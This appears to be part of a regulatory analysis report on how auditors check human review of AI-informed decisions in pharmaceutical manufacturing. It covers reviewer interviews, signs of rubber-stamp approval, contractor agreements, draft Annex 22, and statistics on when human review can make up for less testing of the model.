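The auditor checks whether the reviewer was trained and authorized on the day of the signature, because a current training list can hide a past gap. The reviewer passed the test on 12 January, the plant installed a new version of the model on 1 February, and the reviewer accepted the torn glove on 20 February. No binding rule makes an old test invalid when the model version changes, but given the training duty in section 211.25, the plant should be able to produce its assessment of whether the change called for a retest.

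The auditor also checks when the reviewer gained signing rights, who granted them, and whether the reviewer could have started a batch hold at the time of the review. If only the production manager could start a hold, the plant had made the reviewer responsible without giving them the authority to act.

The auditor asks the person who signed to explain the decision, not a manager who usually answers inspectors' questions. The reviewer may look at the record, since nobody remembers one report out of thousands. "What would have made this event critical?" is a better question than "Did you review it?" A competent reviewer would mention open vials and the last leak test. A reviewer who can only repeat that the model rated the event minor has not given an independent reason for accepting that rating.

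The auditor then asks the reviewer about a time they overrode the model. A good answer explains what evidence contradicted the model and what happened to the batch as a result. The auditor should also ask whether anyone told the model's owner, because other reviewers may have missed the same error. If the reviewer has never overridden an output, the auditor can ask about a case they escalated or have them classify an old report without seeing the model's proposed class.

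Asa Waldstein, a compliance consultant quoted in NutraIngredients, similarly thinks staff should be able to defend the "what and why" of AI-made quality documents. In O'Connell's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU's GMP inspectors' group, says manufacturers need to explain their controls clearly during an inspection and show that they manage risks actively instead of justifying them afterwards. He was talking about sterile manufacturing, not AI, but an interview about accepting an AI-informed decision tests the same thing. A nervous expert may explain a good decision badly, and a fluent speaker may invent a reason on the spot, so the auditor should check the answer against the log.

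An auditor may check what a plant did about a trend. If the plant has a monthly chart of deviation classes by line and site, the auditor chooses one unusual month and asks who noticed it, what they investigated and what changed. If the minutes of three successive meetings contain the words "continue to monitor" and nobody has reread a report, the plant is collecting data without using them.

The auditor looks just as closely at corrective actions. The MHRA expects firms to find real root causes, fix them and verify that the fix worked. For the torn glove, that might mean changing the screen or the workload, then showing that later glove reports were classified correctly.

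### Auditing a document that AI drafted

For a procedure or specification, the auditor traces statements instead of events. They might choose five limits or critical steps, ask for the source of each, and compare the text with the equipment on the line. BioPharm International's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026), by two industry authors, gives suitable questions: which source material did the firm use, who checked the output, what did they change, who approved the result, and where is the evidence? The article notes that a fluently written procedure can still describe a generic step that does not match the site's equipment.

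According to the paper, a firm does not have to keep every informal prompt, but it should decide before an inspection whether the AI workspace forms part of the official record. If the firm relies on comments or approvals stored there to show that a review took place, it will have to produce them and may have to manage the workspace under Part 11.

### Signs of nominal acceptance

Any sign that a reviewer did not really review may have an innocent explanation, so an auditor who treats every fast signature as misconduct will often be wrong. In the table below, "regulator's text" means a regulator has named the sign or a binding rule covers it. The MHRA's signs come from its notice on inspection replies, and this report extends them to acceptances.

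| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would settle it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer signed seconds after opening the report | They had read it earlier, on paper or in another system | Logs from the other system; a fact in the reason that appears only in the source data | Inference |
| The reviewer opened the evidence after signing | The two systems' clocks differ | A comparison of the clocks | Inference |
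| Dozens of signatures fall in the last half hour of a shift | The reviewer read reports all day and signed them together | Times at which they opened the reports | Inference |
| The reviewer made no overrides for months | The model made few errors on easy cases | Blind re-review of accepted outputs | Inference |
| The same reason appears under many different events | The events really were alike, or the form offers only set answers | Comparison of several events with their logs | Regulator's text, extended: MHRA on generic language |
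| The reason contains no detail about the line or batch | The form did not ask for any | The form and the reviewer's explanation | Regulator's text, extended: MHRA on missing detail |
| The reason cites a test or document that does not exist | Someone mistyped or later changed its number | A search of the archive for the right number | Regulator's text, extended: MHRA on false references |
| A long, polished reason does not address the event | The reviewer pasted in background and left out the conclusion | An interview about the decisive fact | Regulator's text, extended: MHRA on wordy replies |
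| The signer does not know a basic requirement | Another qualified person made that part of the decision | The second person's record | Regulator's text: FDA on Purolea's process validation |
| The signer had no training for the task on that date | The training took place but someone filed the record late | Attendance and test data with original dates | Regulator's text: section 211.25 |

Several independent signs are more persuasive than one. Forty fast signatures and forty identical reasons may both result from a badly designed form that fills in the reason automatically. A fast signature, an unopened log and a wrong class on the same report are much harder to explain innocently.

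The absence of these signs proves little, so the auditor should compare some unsuspicious acceptances with their source data too.

### Contractors and quality agreements

A contractor may be the one who accepts an AI-informed decision, for example when a contract manufacturer classifies deviations for a medicine it fills for the plant, or when a service provider extracts side-effect reports. In its letter to Purolea, the FDA wrote that it regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer, which remains responsible for its medicines regardless of their agreement. Section 211.22 also makes the manufacturer's quality control unit responsible for approving or rejecting products that another company makes under contract.

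The FDA's paragraph on contractors does not mention AI. Hubmayr extends it in *What You're Not Told by AI*, arguing that a quality agreement (the contract that divides GMP duties between two companies) is now incomplete in practice if it does not cover AI. This is one author's opinion, published on ISPE's blog, but the problem is real, because a customer may receive a finished deviation record with a name and a class without knowing that a model proposed the class.

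Hubmayr suggests asking contractors where they use AI and for what, what sources it draws on, how their quality records show human review, and which changes to a model or its prompts trigger new testing. For the imagined plant, the answers should lead to specific terms in the agreement:

- The contractor tells the plant before it introduces a model, changes one or uses it for a new task.
- The agreement lists the permitted uses and names the role that accepts each output.
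- The contractor's reviewers pass a test on the plant's products, and the plant can see the results.
- The plant can obtain the original output and audit trail as well as the final decision, including after the contract ends.
- Auditors can choose records themselves and speak to the people who signed them.
- The same terms apply to any company to which the contractor passes the work.

Contractors may object that these terms expose other customers' data or a supplier's trade secrets. The plant does not need the model's code, and an auditor can inspect records on the contractor's premises with other customers' names hidden. But the plant should not accept a questionnaire answer of "human review: yes" in place of records. It should trace several of the contractor's acceptances to their source data, as it would for its own.

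Software suppliers can cause the same difficulty. In the talk that McGhee summarises, Alstrup described a clinical trial inspection at a major pharmaceutical company that had relied on a cloud supplier's assurances about a critical system. The inspectors found that nobody had validated it. The supplier then refused to deal with the auditors, which delayed approval of the medicine by four months. A supplier that withholds an AI system's audit trail could similarly leave a firm unable to defend the AI-informed decisions it accepted, although this case did not concern AI review.

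Companies that outsource pharmacovigilance face more explicit duties. A 2025 EU regulation provides for regular, independent audits of subcontractors but does not define "regular", according to Mondaq's *Update to the pharmacovigilance legislative framework*. RAPS's *Euro Roundup* reports that EMA has updated its guideline on pharmacovigilance inspections to reflect the new rules on subcontractors. A company that pays a provider to check AI-extracted side effects should therefore expect an inspector to ask when it last audited that provider and whether its auditors compared any accepted cases with the original reports.

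## When can human review make up for less testing of the model?

An auditor can find out whether a reviewer examined an output, but people disagree about how far a firm should rely on that examination in critical decisions. Draft Annex 22 implies that a firm can test a model less if it documents and monitors the reviewer's work. The draft does not specify how much review replaces how much testing, but the imagined plant can estimate this.

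### How much testing can a reviewer replace?

Suppose the plant wants its process to miss no more than 5 percent of critical deviations. Let *m* be the share of critical deviations that the model underrates, and *d* the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers never lower a correct "critical" class, the share that the whole process misses is:

m × (1 − d)

Testing the model alone against this limit would take 59 critical deviations, about twenty years' worth. With reviewers, the plant needs fewer. If the model correctly classifies 20 out of 20 critical deviations, about seven years' worth, the plant can be 97.5 percent confident that *m* is below 16.8 percent. Reviewers then have to catch about 70 percent of the model's errors to bring the total below 5 percent. Catching 11 out of 11 seeded errors would show this with 97.5 percent confidence. The two risks of being wrong add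 up to at most 5 percent, so the overall confidence is still 95 percent.

The plant could create the seeded errors by labelling 11 of the same 20 reports "minor". On paper, a short test of the reviewers would then replace testing the model on 39 critical deviations.

The calculation fails if reviewers catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the test. If they catch only 30 percent at work, the process could miss almost 12 percent of critical deviations. The seeded errors may also be too easy to catch, because the model classified all 20 of those reports correctly. The reports it misclassifies may be the ones that mislead people too.

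Review also takes time every year, because the plant tests the model once per version but has to test every reviewer annually. If one report in ten contains an error, a test with 11 errors takes a reviewer more than seven hours. Using review to replace some model testing therefore makes most sense where cases with known answers are scarce, and a firm with thousands of them has little reason to do it.

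Drapeau compares the task to a media fill, in which operators at a sterile plant run the whole filling process with a nutrient liquid instead of the medicine. This tests the people, the room and the process together, and Drapeau wants firms to test reviewer and model together in the same way. AI review is harder to test because a wrong classification stays hidden unless the plant already knows the right one, whereas bacteria that enter the nutrient liquid grow until someone can see them.

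### "No decrease" and the human baseline

Clause 4.3 of the PIC/S draft ("No decrease") would require the model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. The firm would therefore need to measure how well people do the task today, and Drapeau thinks most organisations have not done this.

The imagined plant could measure how well its staff classify events by giving them past reports without a proposed class and comparing their answers with those of independent experts. It should do this before the model goes live, while people still classify every event themselves. It should also report results for critical events separately, because good results on thousands of routine repairs would hide poor results on a few breached barriers.

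Even then, the baseline will be uncertain. If staff underrate 3 of 60 critical events, the observed rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent. The draft does not specify which figure the model would have to match, so a plant that chose 14 percent could approve a model much worse than its staff.

In its comments on the draft, ISPE (2025) argued that the standard should apply only where a direct comparison is possible, because AI may change the process itself. For example, the deviation tool described in Pharmaceutical Online asked the person reporting an event questions, so its reports may have contained facts that older ones lacked. But a firm could use such an exception to avoid measuring its staff at all. Even if the old and new processes use different information, the firm can still run both on the same events and compare the results with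 physical evidence.

The clauses on human review let a firm test a model less, but they do not lower the standard that the model must meet under clause 4.3. Suppose staff working alone miss 5 percent of critical events and a model misses 10 percent, but reviewers catch 80 percent of the model's errors. The model and its reviewers together miss 2 percent, fewer than staff alone. The model would still fail clause 4.3, read literally, because the acceptance criteria apply to the model without its reviewers.

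A firm could argue that a model which only assists people does not replace the process, so the fair comparison is between people's performance with and without the model. The draft does not settle whether this is right. If it is, the reviewers' detection rate becomes part of the acceptance criteria, and the firm has to measure it before and after launch.

### The case for excluding generative AI

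The draft's scope clause excludes language models from critical work because their outputs vary, but variability alone is not a strong reason. Drapeau points out that firms already validate variable methods, such as potency tests that use living cells, by setting limits on the variation and monitoring it. A model with perfectly repeatable outputs can also be dangerous, because if it underrates the risk of torn gloves, it will do so every time.

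A better case for the exclusion comes from four of the draft's other controls, which Drapeau thinks firms would struggle to apply to a typical language model:

- **Independent test data.** The developer trained the model on a vast collection of text that the firm cannot inspect. A good test score may mean only that the model had seen the cases, or near copies of them, before.
- **Explanations.** A language model's account of its own reasoning is more generated text, and may not describe how it reached the answer.
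- **Confidence scores.** A language model's probabilities indicate how likely the next words are, which is different from whether the statement is true. The firm therefore can't rely on an "undecided" flag to catch errors.
- **Change control.** A supplier that hosts the model can change it, or the hidden instructions it runs under, without the firm noticing.

Gaps in testing and controlling a model also make human review less reliable. A good reviewer needs to know which cases the model gets wrong, what it relied on and which version is running. The firm learns much of this from testing and controlling the model, so if it can do neither properly, it depends more on a reviewer who has less information. This is the strongest argument against using human review to justify using models that a firm cannot test.

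Firms can close some of the gaps. Clause 6.1 of the draft allows a firm to collect its test data after training, and a confidential deviation report written after the model's release cannot have been in the training data. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can also keep the version fixed. The problems with explanations and confidence scores are harder to solve.

### The case for a risk-based approach

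ISPE asked regulators to allow generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models in critical work if firms evaluate them rigorously and justify their use based on risk. It objected to the draft's division of uses into "critical" and "non-critical" because the international guideline on quality risk management treats risk as a matter of degree. It pointed to another international document that sorts models into three levels of impact, and to the FDA's proposed graduated approach. It also noted that the draft never defines "direct impact", although the exclusion depends on that phrase.

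The industry association EFPIA (2024) had already proposed weighing three factors: what the firm uses the AI for, how much control the AI has, and how much a person takes part in the decision. Many other respondents to the consultation also opposed banning particular technologies outright, according to GMP Publishing's report of a talk by Brendan Cuddy, the inspectors' chair.

This approach usefully directs attention to harm. A language model that suggests search terms for old deviations and one that clears batches for sale use the same technology but carry very different risks. Banning the technology in critical work also gives firms a reason to describe a use as non-critical, since the draft's controls on non-critical uses are much lighter.

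It is hard to prove that the controls work. For generative models, ISPE suggests measures such as coherence, relevance and the Brier score. Coherence means logical consistency, but a coherent procedure can still contain a wrong temperature limit. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the model gives "minor" a probability of 0.94 for the torn glove and is wrong, that case scores 0.94², or about 0.88, which is very poor, but across 1,000 reports it adds less than 0.001 to the average. A firm could therefore meet a strict target for the average and still miss the most important event.

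Human review needs the same scrutiny as the model. Before a firm lowers the risk rating of an AI use because a person approves the output, it should show how many errors that person catches.

### EMA's workshop questions

In a May 2026 interview with O'Connell, Cuddy said the drafting group would decide whether the text could distinguish models by their impact and how firms can reduce the risks, instead of by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. The drafting group is working with EMA's Quality Innovation Group, which published draft considerations on process models in March 2024. The industry federation IFPMA (2026) notes that these considerations can also apply to AI.

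EMA used its summer workshop to gather evidence on guardrails, the technical controls that prevent, detect or contain wrong outputs. It asked how much human oversight firms would still need alongside guardrails, and whether that oversight would be enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked what should happen when a guardrail fails and what evidence would show that guardrails are reliable enough.

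One question is whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight is sufficient. EMA also asked a more practical question, whether controlling generative AI might take such disproportionate effort that firms should not use it for some functions. For example, if a firm needs two experts to check every sentence, it might do better to have one of them write the document.

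EMA's draft agenda assigned EFPIA the sessions on the limits of risk-based mitigation and on human oversight (35 minutes), and Martin Heitmann of ISPE the 75-minute session on validation. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have published the report or a revised draft. The July 2025 exclusion therefore remains the published position.

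### Can single reviews carry a critical decision?

Some critics doubt that approving outputs one by one is much of a safeguard. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) argues that if people accept an output mainly because a system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even though a person formally makes it. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody but frequently followed the tool's recommendation.

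Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, which means the organisation treats the system as if it were operating autonomously. Under this presumption, the imagined plant could not use human review to justify less testing. It would have to test its deviation model as if nobody were going to check the proposed classes, and treat any errors that reviewers caught as an additional benefit.

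EDPS wrote about decisions that affect individuals' rights, not about medicines. Its presumption depends on how heavily people rely on the system, which a plant can measure. The plant should assume that its reviewers are simply following the model unless it has evidence to the contrary, such as reviewers catching most seeded errors and blind re-reviews finding few mistakes.

Individual reviews also miss patterns. When a model underrated deviations from a packaging site, the pattern became clear only after months of results, and by then a plant may have sold the affected batches. Comparing results over time can correct a process, but too late to protect patients who received the first affected batches, so it does not replace testing the model on each site beforehand.

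### Should a well-tested model need less review?

ISPE objected to the draft's suggestion that some uses may need a review of every output. It argued that this could discourage firms from using machine learning, and that automated monitoring could send unusual cases to experts instead. It proposed wording that would base the level of review on the criticality of the process and the testing of the model.

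There is a good statistical argument for this. If reviewers catch half of a model's errors (*d* = 0.50) but wrongly override 1 percent of its correct outputs (*f* = 0.01), checking everything improves accuracy only when the model's error rate is above about 2 percent:

f / (d + f) = 0.01 / (0.50 + 0.01) ≈ 2%

With a better model, reviewers add more errors than they remove.

That result assumes all errors are equally harmful. Suppose instead that accepting a critical event as minor does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary override. Review then reduces harm if more than about one output in 50,000 is a critical event that the model rated as minor. The imagined plant has three critical events a year among 10,000 reports. If its model rates 5 percent of critical events as minor, it makes this error about once in 67,000 reports, and reviewing every report would do slightly more harm than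 good. But if all the critical events come from the quarter of reports that concern sterile filling, the error rate there is about one in 17,000, and reviewing those reports is clearly worthwhile.

The ratio of 1,000 is invented, and the calculation leaves out less serious errors and the cost of reviewers' time. It still shows why a plant should concentrate review on certain kinds of event. In the United States, the quality unit must review and approve production records, so the plant could vary the depth of review but could not remove the human reviewer.

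The plant should also judge whether the model is well tested separately for each kind of event. Thousands of correct classifications of routine repairs are little evidence that the model will classify breached barriers correctly. ISPE's automated monitoring would miss a torn glove that the model rated as minor with high confidence, so the plant should choose cases for full review the same way it chooses cases that need written reasons.

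### Three conditions

Whether human review can make up for less testing depends on the use. Three conditions separate the stronger cases from the weaker ones.

- **The reviewer can check the output independently.** This means comparing it with evidence that the model neither wrote nor selected. Otherwise the reviewer can judge only whether it sounds plausible.
- **Checking costs less than doing the task.** If a proper check takes as long as the original work, the firm saves time only when reviewers skip part of the check.
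- **An error would show before it reaches a patient.** If later steps would reveal it, the reviewer is one of several barriers. If not, the firm needs a well-tested model and a good reviewer.

| Use | Independent check | Cheaper than doing the task | Error shows in time | Can review make up for less testing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted procedure | Yes, against source documents and a separate list of contents | Usually | Often, if staff try it out first | Largely |
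| Deviation class | Yes, with the line's logs | Barely | Rarely, once someone closes the event as minor | Only where no product could have been exposed |
| Extracted safety report | Yes, against the original report | Yes for copied facts, less so for omissions | Sometimes, through similar reports | For copied facts |
| Batch release recommendation | Only by repeating most of the review | No | No | No |

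Human review can best make up for less testing when the model drafts a procedure, even if it is a language model. Once the quality unit approves the text, it stays the same, so variation in the model's output no longer matters. Reviewers can take days to check the draft, and operators can try it out before anyone uses it to make medicine. Tracing 200 statements to their sources at two minutes each would take nearly seven hours, which is usually less than writing the procedure from scratch.

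One wrong limit can still affect every batch made under the procedure. A trial run will not reveal a storage temperature that slowly spoils the product, so someone also has to trace the limits to their sources. The current draft also leaves unclear whether drafting such a procedure counts as a critical application.

To check a deviation class properly, a reviewer has to read the report and the logs, which is nearly all the work of classifying the event. The plant would do better to have a person classify the event first and then use the model for a second opinion that can raise the class but never lower it. If the person misses 10 percent of critical events, the model misses 5 percent, and their errors are independent, together they would miss only 0.5 percent. The real figure will be higher because some reports are hard for both. A poor model in this role mainly causes unnecessary investigations,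 so the plant can accept more uncertainty about the model's performance.

Draft Annex 22 covers only manufacturing, so it does not apply to extracted safety reports. A reviewer can check a date or a dose quickly, but looking for omissions in a long hospital record may take most of the review time. Other reports may reveal a common side effect even if one case is missed, but a missed case of a rare side effect may be one of the few that could have warned doctors.

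A large company has thousands of past reports from which staff have already extracted the facts. After experts check a sample of these reports, the company can use the sample to test whether the model omits facts or misjudges seriousness. Reviewers find these errors hardest to catch, and the company has little need to rely on human review to make up for less testing of them. The test should exclude published case reports, since a language model may have seen them in training.

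A batch release recommendation meets none of the three conditions. The model would condense hundreds of records into "certify" or "do not certify", and the Qualified Person could not check that answer without repeating much of the review behind it. No later step except a recall would protect patients from a wrong certification. A release recommendation from a model that the firm cannot fully test is a good candidate for EMA's category of decisions for which no combination of guardrails and oversight is enough.

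The same model could still help by listing specific concerns, such as a yield outside its limit on a named page. The Qualified Person can check each concern in minutes. An empty list must not count as a reason to certify. Staff also have to carry out the same review as before, because a list of problems can discourage people from looking for others.
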